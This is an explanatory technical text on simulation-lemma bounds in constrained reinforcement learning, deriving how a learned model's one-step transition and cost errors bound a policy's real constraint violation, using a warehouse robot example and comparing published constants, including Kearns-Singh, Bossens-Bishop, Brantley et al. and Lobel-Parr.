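# Simulation-lemma bounds: from model error to constraint violation

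## Constrained decision problems and learned models

A simulation lemma is a theorem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. It bounds how far a policy's expected return or expected cost in a model of an environment can be from the true value, given the model's error in predicting a single step. Engineers train policies in models because mistakes there, such as a warehouse robot running into workers, harm nobody. If the robot's policy keeps its expected cost within a budget in the model, the lemma bounds how far its expected cost in the real warehouse can exceed that budget, given the model's one-step error.

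*SPiDR* (2025) studies a strict version of this question for policies transferred from simulators to physical systems. The learner can use the simulator freely but never interacts with the real environment, and its policy must still meet the constraint budget in the real environment on its first deployment.

A policy that succeeds in a model may still fail in reality, because optimization exploits any model error that makes a dangerous action look safe. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the simulator's shortest path to the goal runs through a state that is unrecoverable in reality, so the best policy in the simulator fails completely outside it. The example proves that this can happen, but not how often it does. Measuring the frequency requires experiments such as those in *Probably Safe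 Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which pairs each of three benchmark environments with a deliberately optimistic simulator and reports the share of policies that exceed the real cost limit over 20 training runs. A simulation lemma gives an upper bound, computable before deployment, on the gap between a policy's results in the model and in reality.

### The constrained problem

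The standard description of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the meaning of "Markov". A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state. Its expected return is the average, over all the ways in which events can unfold, of its discounted sum of rewards:

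$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second stream of numbers, a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step, and a budget $d$. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

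Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph for this framework. Routledge, its publisher, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, few losses and high throughput. In safety problems, the cost can stand for energy, money, wear or nearness to a person. A budget lets the designer state the limit on this cost directly. Subtracting a penalty from the reward instead would require the designer to choose an exchange rate between reward and harm, and the resulting harm would depend on that choice.

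Papers differ on where the budget applies. *SPiDR* averages the cost over a distribution of starting states, and $J_C$ here follows that convention. Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, limit the expected cost from the agent's current state. This is more demanding, because the average can stay within the budget even when the expected cost from some starting states exceeds it.

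$J_R$ and $J_C$ have the same form, so a bound on the error in expected return becomes a bound on the error in expected cost when the cost replaces the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this similarity as a reason for the popularity of this type of constraint, because it lets an algorithm add a weighted cost to the reward and optimize the sum.

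### Three kinds of constraint

Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Two are relevant here: a limit on discounted cost and a limit on the probability of ever entering a failure state. The undiscounted version of the first, a limit on total cost over a fixed number of steps, is also relevant, but they do not list it separately.

The discounted form is the constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ given above. It suits tasks with no natural end, but it gives less weight to later harm. With a discount of 0.99, five consecutive steps that each cost 1 add 4.90 to the sum if they come at the start, but only 0.66 if they begin at step 200.

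Total cost over $T$ steps is undiscounted, so every step counts equally. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, illustrates cumulative limits with an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Limiting only the expected energy use is inadequate here, because a car whose *average* consumption just equals its charge may run out on about half of its trips. Controlling how often this happens requires a constraint on the probability that the total exceeds the limit, which the review lists as a separate type.

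A failure-probability constraint ignores how long the trouble lasts and asks only whether it ever occurs. If $F$ is the set of failure states, the requirement reads

$$\Pr\big(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \le \delta.$$

A limit on the probability of ever failing is the natural constraint for collisions. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. A suitable cost limit does imply the probability limit, but not the reverse. Suppose each step in $F$ costs 1. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of ever failing is at most the expected number of steps spent in $F$. A policy that keeps this expected number below $\delta$ therefore also keeps its failure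 probability below $\delta$.

A low probability of entering $F$ does not guarantee a low expected count of steps in $F$. A robot that enters $F$ in 5% of its runs and stays there for 20 steps each time has an expected count of 1, twenty times its failure probability. A limit of 0.05 on the count would rule this robot out even if a 5% failure probability were acceptable. A generous budget, however, does not keep the failure probability low. With a budget of 5, a policy may enter $F$ in every run if it spends at most five steps there on average. A limit on the average share of unsafe steps does not guarantee a low failure probability either. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, note that such a condition is necessary but not sufficient for safety over a whole run.

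Discounting weakens the implication further, and Mestres and colleagues quantify the effect. Suppose the target is a failure probability of at most 5% over 100 steps. The designer allows an average of 0.0005 failures per step and applies a discount factor of 0.99 to both the failures and the allowance. Their formula then guarantees a failure probability of at most about 8.6%, because a failure at the last step has a weight of only 0.37 in the sum. A stricter allowance restores the 5% guarantee but makes the policy more conservative.

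The probability of failure can also be written exactly as an expected cost. If the state records whether a failure has already happened, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the first entry into $F$ and 0 to every other step. The undiscounted expected cost over $T$ steps then equals the failure probability, so results about expected cost apply to it directly.

### The model and its one-step error

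*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as an abstraction of the environment's dynamics that the agent can interact with instead of the environment. It consists of predicted transition probabilities $\hat P$ and, where the designer does not already know them, predicted rewards and costs. A hat marks any quantity computed in the model, so $\hat J_C(\pi)$ is the predicted cost of policy $\pi$. With few states, one can learn $\hat P$ by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, and using those fractions as the estimated probabilities. With many or continuous states, one instead trains a neural network on recorded transitions by supervised learning. Hand-written physics simulators also count as models.

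Suppose the robot has taken the same action from the same place 500 times. It ended in an empty aisle 455 times, in an aisle with a worker at a distance 40 times, and within arm's reach of a worker 5 times. The model built from these counts compares with the true probabilities as follows.

| Next state | True probability | Model | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
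| Worker at a distance | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Worker within reach | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event, where an event is any set of outcomes $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \max_A |p(A)-q(A)| = \tfrac12 \sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

In the table, the total variation distance is 0.01, and the event "worker within reach" has this maximum difference in probability. The sum on the right, without the half, is the L1 distance, here 0.02. The half appears because both distributions add up to 1, so any probability removed from some states in the model is added to others, and the L1 distance counts both changes.

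The total variation error looks small, but the model predicts a dangerous encounter with half its true probability. Total variation measures absolute differences in probability, not ratios, so a model with a low error can be badly wrong about the rare, harmful events that matter most.

The one-step transition error $\epsilon_P$ is the total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions, taken as either the maximum over all state-action pairs or an average over some of them. Luo and colleagues point out that a small maximum error is hard to achieve or even assess, whereas a learner minimizes an average loss over its training data. The cost-prediction error $\epsilon_c$ is the corresponding error in the predicted cost of a single step.

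Authors also measure model error in different ways. Luo and colleagues state the lemma's condition in L1 distance, as do the course notes *Approximate Planning*, so their figure for a given model is twice its total variation distance. Older work bounds the error in each transition probability separately, and many small errors can add up. With 1,000 possible next states and an error of up to 0.0001 in each probability, the total variation distance can reach 0.05. Total variation also ignores how near two states are, so a model that misplaces the robot by a millimetre can have the maximum error of 1. For this reason, analyses of continuous states often use the Wasserstein distance.

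### Cost-to-go, occupancy and effective horizon

The cost-to-go of a state is the expected cost still to be paid from there under a given policy:

$$V_C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k c(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t=s\Big].$$

The cost-to-go of a state equals the expected cost of the present step plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost-to-go of the next state, and its average over starting states is $J_C(\pi)$. Cost-to-go determines how much an error in predicting the next state changes the predicted cost. If the model predicts that a robot will enter the wrong aisle, but both aisles have the same cost-to-go, the error doesn't change the predicted cost.

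Occupancy describes the same policy by where it spends its time. For each state-action pair it adds up the discounted probabilities of being there:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a), \qquad J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

When costs are 0 or 1, the expected cost is the total occupancy of the costly pairs. The occupancies of all pairs sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and some authors divide by this total to obtain a probability distribution. A policy's occupancy in the model differs from its occupancy in the real environment because a wrong transition changes the next state and all the later ones. It also differs from the occupancy of the policy that gathered the training data, so a model that is accurate where there is data can be inaccurate on the pairs the new policy visits.

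The total $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. With a discount of 0.99, it is 100. Paternain and colleagues remark that discounted and fixed-length problems become equivalent when the length is drawn from a geometric distribution. For example, if a process ends with probability 0.01 after every step, it lasts 100 steps on average, and its expected undiscounted cost equals the discounted cost of the same process running forever.

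Costs beyond the horizon still count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, and it takes about 460 to reach 99%. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, give a length that suffices for any accuracy $\epsilon$. For costs of at most 1, it is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}$, or about 691 steps if the omitted steps may contribute no more than 0.1.

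### A robot with a budget of 5

The warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step it spends within reach of a worker and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a robot that is always within reach incurs the largest possible discounted cost, 100. The budget is 5, and a policy optimized in the model has a predicted discounted cost of 4. The model's maximum one-step transition error over all state-action pairs is 0.01. The per-step costs are known exactly.

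In terms of occupancy, the model predicts that the robot will spend 4% of its discounted time within reach of someone, and the budget allows 5%. The true cost can therefore exceed the predicted cost of 4 by at most 1, a hundredth of the full range, without violating the constraint. The prediction is also an average over runs, so it could reflect a cost near 4 in every run, or a cost of 0 in 96% of runs and 100 in the remaining 4%.

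### Where the lemma comes from

Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma for a different purpose. They wanted an agent that provably comes close to the best return after a number of actions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Earlier guarantees for learning in general Markov decision processes were asymptotic, with no limit on how long an agent might take to reach optimal behaviour. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online bibliography, dates the first version of their paper to a 1998 conference.

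Their agent builds its model by counting. In a state that is not yet "known", it takes the action it has tried least often there. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. The agent then plans on the known states alone, treating everything else as a single unexplored region. Either some plan within the known states earns nearly the best possible return, or some plan has a good chance of soon reaching the unexplored region, where the agent can learn more.

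The argument depends on what "often enough" means, which the lemma determines by showing how accurate the estimates must be before returns in the model can be used in place of real ones. The number of visits that Kearns and Singh derive grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 16. This growth is polynomial, as their theorem requires, but hardly practical for a large problem.

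The agent in the original work could always collect more data when its model was not accurate enough. The owner of a robot trained in a simulator has a model whose error is fixed, and needs to know how much harm that error may do. Bossens and Bishop later extended the lemma to costs, for an agent that must stay within a budget while it explores. They require the model to match the per-step costs as well as the rewards and transitions, and they prove a "Constrained Simulation Lemma" by essentially the original argument.

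## From one-step error to error in return and cost

Kearns and Singh proved their lemma by comparing the probabilities of whole paths in the model and in reality. A shorter proof starts from the Bellman equations, which relate the cost-to-go of each state to that of its successors. It first derives an exact formula for the cost gap, the difference between a policy's true expected cost and the model's prediction.

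### The exact identity

Fix a policy $\pi$, and write $V$ for its cost-to-go in the real environment and $\hat V$ for its cost-to-go in the model. The two Bellman equations are

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

$$\hat V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\hat c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')\Big].$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a difference between $PV$ and $\hat P\hat V$, in which the transition probabilities and the cost-to-go both change at once. To separate the two changes, add and subtract $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')$, the model's cost-to-go averaged over the real next state. The result is

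$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\delta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)\Big],$$

$$\delta(s,a)=c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s').$$

The model's one-step error, $\delta(s,a)$, consists of the error in the predicted cost and the error in predicting the next state's cost-to-go.

The last term of the first equation has the same form as its left side, one step later and multiplied by $\gamma$. The equation can therefore be substituted into itself. After $n$ substitutions, the right side contains the discounted one-step errors at the first $n$ steps of the real system, plus a remainder of at most $\gamma^n c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. The remainder vanishes as $n$ grows. Averaging over starting states gives

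$$J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\delta(s,a).$$

The cost gap is thus the sum of the one-step errors, each weighted by how often the real system visits that state-action pair. This identity holds for every policy, including one optimized in the model, but optimization changes how much weight each error gets.

The derivation assumes that the model and the environment have the same distribution of starting states. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) removes this assumption by adding an artificial first state from which the real starting state is drawn. An error in the starting distribution then becomes an ordinary transition error.

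### The mirror image

One could equally add and subtract $\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$, the true cost-to-go averaged over the *predicted* next state. The same steps then lead to

$$J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu^\pi(s,a)\Big[c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big].$$

The weights are now the visits in the model, and the cost-to-go is the true one.

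A warehouse with three states shows how both formulas can be exact. The robot starts at a junction, enters a busy aisle with probability 0.05 and a clear aisle otherwise, and stays in that aisle forever. Only steps in the busy aisle have a cost, which is 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost-to-go in the busy aisle is 100, so the expected discounted cost from the junction is $0.99\times0.05\times100=4.95$.

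Suppose the model has the junction right, but in the model the robot leaves the busy aisle for the clear one with probability 0.01 at each step. The model's cost-to-go in the busy aisle is then only 50.25, and the predicted cost is 2.49. The two identities split the gap of 2.46 differently:

| Form of the identity | Discounted steps in the busy aisle | Error per step | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
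| Real occupancy, model's cost-to-go | 4.95 | 0.50 | 2.46 |
| Model's occupancy, true cost-to-go | 2.49 | 0.99 | 2.46 |

The first form is useful when the designer has recordings of the policy in the real environment. The designer can compute $\hat V$ from the model, and each recorded step gives a sample of $\delta$, equal to the observed cost plus $\gamma\hat V$ at the observed next state, minus the model's prediction of that sum. The recordings also give a direct estimate of the true cost, but the one-step errors show where the gap arises.

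Before deployment there are no such recordings, so the mirror-image form is more convenient. The designer can run the policy in the model as often as necessary, so its occupancy there is easy to estimate. The true cost-to-go is unknown, so in practice the designer replaces it with an upper bound and combines this with an estimate of the model's error at each state-action pair. Methods that add a penalty for model error to the predicted cost build on this form.

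The true cost-to-go $V$ also has a statistical advantage. If the policy is chosen in advance, $V$ does not depend on the data used to estimate $\hat P$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can stray from its mean, then bounds the error in the expected $V$ at a given state-action pair. This bound does not depend on the number of states. The same argument fails for $\hat V$, because $\hat V$ depends on the same data as $\hat P$.

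### From the identity to the standard bound

The identity contains quantities that are unknown before deployment, so a usable bound replaces them with maxima. Let $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_P$ be the largest cost-prediction error and the largest one-step transition error over all state-action pairs. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) uses the same bound on transition error to define when two environments are close. Suppose that true and predicted costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$. Four inequalities lead from the identity to the bound, and each discards some information.

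The triangle inequality comes first. It replaces every error with its absolute value:

$$|J_C-\hat J_C|\le\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\Big(|c-\hat c|+\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\hat V(s')\Big|\Big).$$

This ignores the fact that errors can cancel. A model that overstates the cost in one aisle and understates it in another may predict the total correctly, but the bound adds the sizes of the two errors.

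Next comes the inequality that connects total variation to expected values:

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\hat V(s')\Big|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\,\big(\max\hat V-\min\hat V\big).$$

If the model shifts a probability of 0.01 from one state to another, the expected cost-to-go changes by 0.01 times the difference in cost-to-go between the two states. The inequality uses the largest possible difference, between the states with the lowest and highest cost-to-go, so it does not depend on which states the model confuses. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static predicts the value of every policy exactly, but its total variation error is close to the maximum of 1 if the picture is part of the state.

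The third step bounds the range of the cost-to-go by $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The range reaches this limit only if the policy incurs zero cost forever from one state and the maximum cost forever from another, as in the two aisles above. For many policies it is far smaller. The designer can avoid this step too, by computing $\hat V$ and using its actual range. If $\hat V$ varies by only 10 between states instead of 100, the transition part of the bound shrinks by a factor of ten.

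Finally, the proof replaces the error at each pair with the largest error anywhere. The occupancies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\frac{\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This ignores how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The bound is the same whether the robot passes the badly modelled spot once or stays there all day, although an average error over the pairs it visits would be enough for a bound.

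The two terms have different powers of the effective horizon because a wrong transition affects later steps and a wrong cost does not. A wrong cost can occur at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and each time it affects only that step. A wrong transition can occur just as often, but it also puts the system in the wrong state, which can affect about another $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

The course notes *Model approximation* (2024) prove the same bound without any unrolling. They show that the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ over all states is at most the largest one-step error plus $\gamma$ times that same difference. Rearranging bounds the difference by the largest one-step error divided by $1-\gamma$. The proof works with either cost-to-go function in the one-step error, so one can choose whichever gives the smaller bound. The bound holds for every starting state, not only on average over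 starting states.

For the warehouse robot with a budget of 5, the costs are known exactly, so the first term is zero. The second is

$$\frac{0.99\times1\times0.01}{(1-0.99)^2}=99.$$

With a predicted cost of 4, the bound allows a true cost of up to 103. No policy can incur more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing for this robot when the model is wrong by one percentage point per step.

### Why published constants differ

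Published versions of the lemma differ by small factors, mostly because their authors measure the same things differently.

Versions of the bound differ in whether they use total variation or the L1 distance, which is twice as large, and in whether they use the range of the cost-to-go or its maximum. Adding a constant to the cost-to-go of every state does not change $\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\hat V(s')$, because both distributions sum to 1. The function can therefore be centred on zero, which makes its largest absolute value half its range. The L1 distance times half the range equals total variation times the range. A proof that multiplies the L1 distance by the unshifted maximum gives a bound twice as large whenever costs run from 0 upwards. For rewards between −1 and 1, the function's limits are already centred on zero, so the two versions agree.

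Dann and colleagues use total variation but omit the leading $\gamma$, which appears because a transition error has no effect until the second step. The bound still holds without this factor but is slightly larger.

Some formulas bound a different quantity. *Model approximation* bounds how much worse the model's best policy is than the truly best policy in a problem without constraints. The comparison has two prediction errors, one for each policy, which doubles the bound. The notes call their distance total variation, but the constant in their formula matches their proof only if the term means L1 distance.

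| Version of the transition term | What it bounds | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation times range | Prediction error of one policy | 99 |
| Dann and colleagues, without the leading $\gamma$ | Prediction error of any policy | 100 |
| L1 distance times maximum | Prediction error of one policy | 198 |
| *Model approximation* | Loss from using the model's best policy | 198 |

Confusing L1 distance with total variation distance can make the bound false, even though the two differ only by a factor of 2 and the bound is loose. The L1 version with half the range is $\gamma c_{\max}\lVert P-\hat P\rVert_1/\big(2(1-\gamma)^2\big)$. Using the robot's total variation error of 0.01 in place of the L1 distance gives 49.5. In the three-state warehouse, where the total variation error is exactly 0.01, a robot that starts in the busy aisle has a true cost of 100 and a predicted cost of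 50.25. The gap is 49.75, which exceeds 49.5.

Another theorem by Dann and colleagues has one explicit factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a second inside its coverage constant $\kappa$. It multiplies the model's error on the training data by $\kappa$, the largest ratio between a policy's occupancy of a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. With a discount of 0.99, the occupancies sum to 100 and the shares sum to 1, so $\kappa$ is at least 100.

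### One transition error, two gaps

For rewards, the same steps give

$$J_R(\pi)-\hat J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\Big[r-\hat r+\gamma\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\hat V_R(s')\Big],$$

where $\hat V_R$ is the expected return still to come in the model. The occupancy and the transition error $P-\hat P$ are the same as before. If rewards and costs have the same maximum, the transition terms of the two bounds are identical.

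The gaps in return and cost can be very different, because each weights the transition error by its own value function. Suppose the model of the three-state warehouse now describes both aisles correctly but errs at the junction, where it gives the busy aisle a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.05. The predicted cost is 3.96 and the true cost is 4.95. If the robot earns a reward of 1 per step in either aisle and nothing at the junction, its return is 99 both in the model and in reality, because the return does not depend on which aisle it enters.

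Changing the reward in the busy aisle changes the size and the sign of the return gap, while the cost gap stays the same:

| Reward per step in the busy aisle | Predicted return | True return | Return gap | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.21 | 98.01 | −0.20 | +0.99 |
| 1.0 | 99.00 | 99.00 | 0 | +0.99 |
| 1.2 | 99.79 | 99.99 | +0.20 | +0.99 |

Comparing the model's predicted returns with the actual returns would reveal no error in the second case. In the third, the robot earns slightly more than the model predicted, but its cost is 25% higher than predicted. Accurate return predictions are therefore no evidence that a model predicts costs accurately, unless return and cost depend on the same features of the state.

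The example also shows how loose the last step of the proof can make the bound. The model's largest transition error is 0.01, so the standard bound is again 99. The actual cost gap is a hundredth of that, because the robot passes the junction only once, while the bound allows for the same error at every step.

### The lemma with constraints

The Constrained Simulation Lemma of Bossens and Bishop concerns a model in which every reward, every cost and every single transition probability is within $\alpha$ of its true value. (Their definition prints $\epsilon$ as the tolerance for transitions, but the proof uses $\alpha$.) If

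$$\alpha=O\!\left(\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{STG}\Big)^2\right),$$

then the predicted return and the predicted cost are both within $\epsilon$ of the truth, from every state and for every policy. Here $S$ is the number of states, $T$ the number of steps after which the rest of the discounted sum is negligible, and $G$ the largest possible return or cost.

The proof follows Kearns and Singh in comparing paths. It cuts every path off after $T$ steps, then sets aside those containing a transition whose true probability is at most $\beta$. A path contains such a transition with probability at most $TS\beta$, so these paths contribute little to the expected cost. On the remaining paths every transition has a probability above $\beta$, so an absolute error of $\alpha$ is a *relative* error of at most $\alpha/\beta$, and the probability of a whole path is wrong by a factor of at most $(1\pm\alpha/\beta)^T$.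 A small $\beta$ makes the first group negligible but increases the relative error in the second. Setting $\beta=\sqrt\alpha$ balances the two, which produces the square in the formula. Estimating a probability to within $\alpha$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, so the number of required visits grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

This proof requires a far more accurate model than the standard bound does. Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 states, rewards are also at most 1, and the designer wants a cost gap of at most 1. With the constant of 1/144 that Bossens and Bishop derive for practical use, each probability must be correct to within about $3\times10^{-18}$. The standard bound requires a total variation error of at most about 0.0001, which an error of at most $2\times10^{-7}$ in each probability guarantees. The path argument is more than ten orders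 of magnitude stricter for the same conclusion.

Brantley and colleagues use the Bellman equations instead. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, without discounting, and consume several resources, each with its own limit. They define the Bellman error of a state-action pair as its value under the model minus its value when the first step follows the real environment and all later steps follow the model. For a cost, this error is $-\delta(s,a)$ with $\gamma=1$. Their simulation lemma states that, for the reward and every cost, the model's value minus the true value equals the expected sum of Bellman errors along real trajectories. This is the first identity above with the sign reversed.

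They then turn the identity into a statement about the constraint. Their planner selects only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. In the discounted notation, the true cost of such a policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi)-d\le\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,|\delta(s,a)|.$$

The only assumption this inequality needs about the model is that the policy is feasible in it. The matching result for rewards needs more, because it compares the chosen policy with the best feasible policy in the real environment. That best policy must also be feasible in the model, and its predicted return must not be too low. To ensure this, Brantley and colleagues raise the predicted rewards and lower the predicted costs of actions the agent has rarely tried.

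Lowering predicted costs encourages exploration, but the agent may exceed its limits while it learns. The inequality caps the average excess over $k$ episodes at an amount that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Bossens and Bishop set a stricter goal and use their lemma to keep the expected cost within the budget throughout learning, with high probability. Brantley and colleagues would tolerate an advertiser occasionally overspending, but they call for careful review where decisions can injure people.

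A constraint also makes the error harder to bound. Without one, an optimal policy is optimal from every state, and the best proofs use this to limit how the error grows with the number of states. A constrained optimum is guaranteed to be optimal only for the given starting distribution, because it may have a lower return from one state so that it can incur more cost from another. Brantley and colleagues therefore require their error bound to hold simultaneously for every value function in a fine grid. This makes their guarantee weaker than the unconstrained one by a factor of $\sqrt S$, or about 32 for a warehouse with 1,000 states.

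## Growth with horizon and discount

The standard bound for the warehouse robot is as high as 99 because one wrong transition can change the cost of every later step. The bound therefore multiplies the one-step error by nearly the square of the effective horizon.

### Two robots that drift apart

Suppose a real robot and a simulated one start in the same state and follow the same policy. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) restates the fact that one can always draw a pair of outcomes, one from each of two distributions, so that they differ with probability exactly equal to the total variation distance. This is called a coupling. If the two robots' transitions are coupled this way, then at each step where they are still in the same state, they separate with probability at most $\epsilon_P$. By the union bound, the probability that they have separated by step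 $t$ is at most $t\epsilon_P$.

While the robots are together, they incur the same cost. Once they have separated, their costs can differ by up to $c_{\max}$ at every later step, even if the model makes no further mistake. The expected costs at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $t\,\epsilon_P\,c_{\max}$, and the discounted sum of these differences is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, t\,\epsilon_P\,c_{\max}=\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

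This is the transition term of the standard bound, which the Bellman equations gave by another route.

For a task that lasts exactly $H$ steps, without discounting, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\epsilon_P\,c_{\max}=\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\epsilon_P\,c_{\max},$$

or about $H^2/2$ times the one-step error. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states a finite-horizon simulation lemma that leads to the same total. It adds up, over the steps of the task, the error in predicting the cost still to come, which is larger early in the task because more steps remain. Both sums count pairs of steps, an earlier one with a wrong transition and a later one with a wrong cost, and $H$ steps contain $H(H-1)/2$ such pairs.

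With a maximum cost of 1 per step and an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.45 for a task of 10 steps, 49.5 for 100 steps and 199 for 200 steps. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the bound, while the largest possible cost only doubles. (When designers measure the error as a distance between states instead of a difference in probability, the growth can even be exponential.)

The discounted bound of 99 is twice the 49.5 for a fixed length of 100 steps, although both problems have a horizon of 100. If the discount represents a 1% chance that the run ends after each step, some runs last several hundred steps. Because the bound grows with the square of the length, these long runs account for most of it. The average of $H(H-1)/2$ over the random lengths is 9,900, compared with 4,950 when every run lasts 100 steps.

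### More than all the probability

The estimate $t\epsilon_P$ is accurate for small $t$, but it eventually exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions. With an error of 0.01, it reaches 1 at step 100 and 2 at step 200. Steps from 100 onwards contribute about 73 to the robot's bound of 99. Capping the distance at 1 would reduce the bound to about 63.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this excess to the standard proof, which adds a fresh error of $\epsilon_P$ at every step, including for robots that have already separated. They track what the two state distributions still have in common. Let $p_t$ and $\hat p_t$ be the real and predicted distributions after $t$ steps. Their overlap is

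$$m_t=\sum_s o_t(s),\qquad o_t(s)=\min\big(p_t(s),\hat p_t(s)\big),$$

which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. In the earlier table of three next states, for example, the overlap is 0.90 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.99.

The overlap starts at 1, because both robots start in the same state. Whatever probability the two distributions share at a state $s$, the true and predicted transitions from $s$ send at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_P$ of it to the same next states. Each step therefore preserves at least that fraction of the overlap:

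$$m_{t+1}\ge(1-\epsilon_P)\,m_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_t\ge(1-\epsilon_P)^t.$$

(The printed proof takes the maximum over states at this point, but it should take the minimum.) With an error of 0.01, at least 37% of the probability still overlaps after 100 steps, and at least 13% after 200.

The rest of the proof turns overlap into cost. Suppose that true and predicted costs lie between 0 and 1, and that the true expected cost is the higher of the two. The opposite case is symmetrical. Write $c(s)$ and $\hat c(s)$ for the true and predicted costs in state $s$, averaged over the policy's actions. The difference in expected cost at step $t$ then splits into

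$$\sum_s\big(p_t(s)-o_t(s)\big)c(s)+\sum_s o_t(s)\big(c(s)-\hat c(s)\big)-\sum_s\big(\hat p_t(s)-o_t(s)\big)\hat c(s).$$

Outside the overlap, the real robot's cost is at most 1, so it adds at most $1-m_t$. Inside the overlap, only the cost-prediction error contributes, adding at most $\epsilon_c m_t$. The simulated robot's cost outside the overlap is subtracted and is never negative, so dropping it can only raise the bound. Taking absolute values of all three sums instead would count the separated probability twice.

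The difference at step $t$ is thus at most $1-(1-\epsilon_c)(1-\epsilon_P)^t$. Adding up the discounted differences gives Lobel and Parr's theorem:

$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P)}.$$

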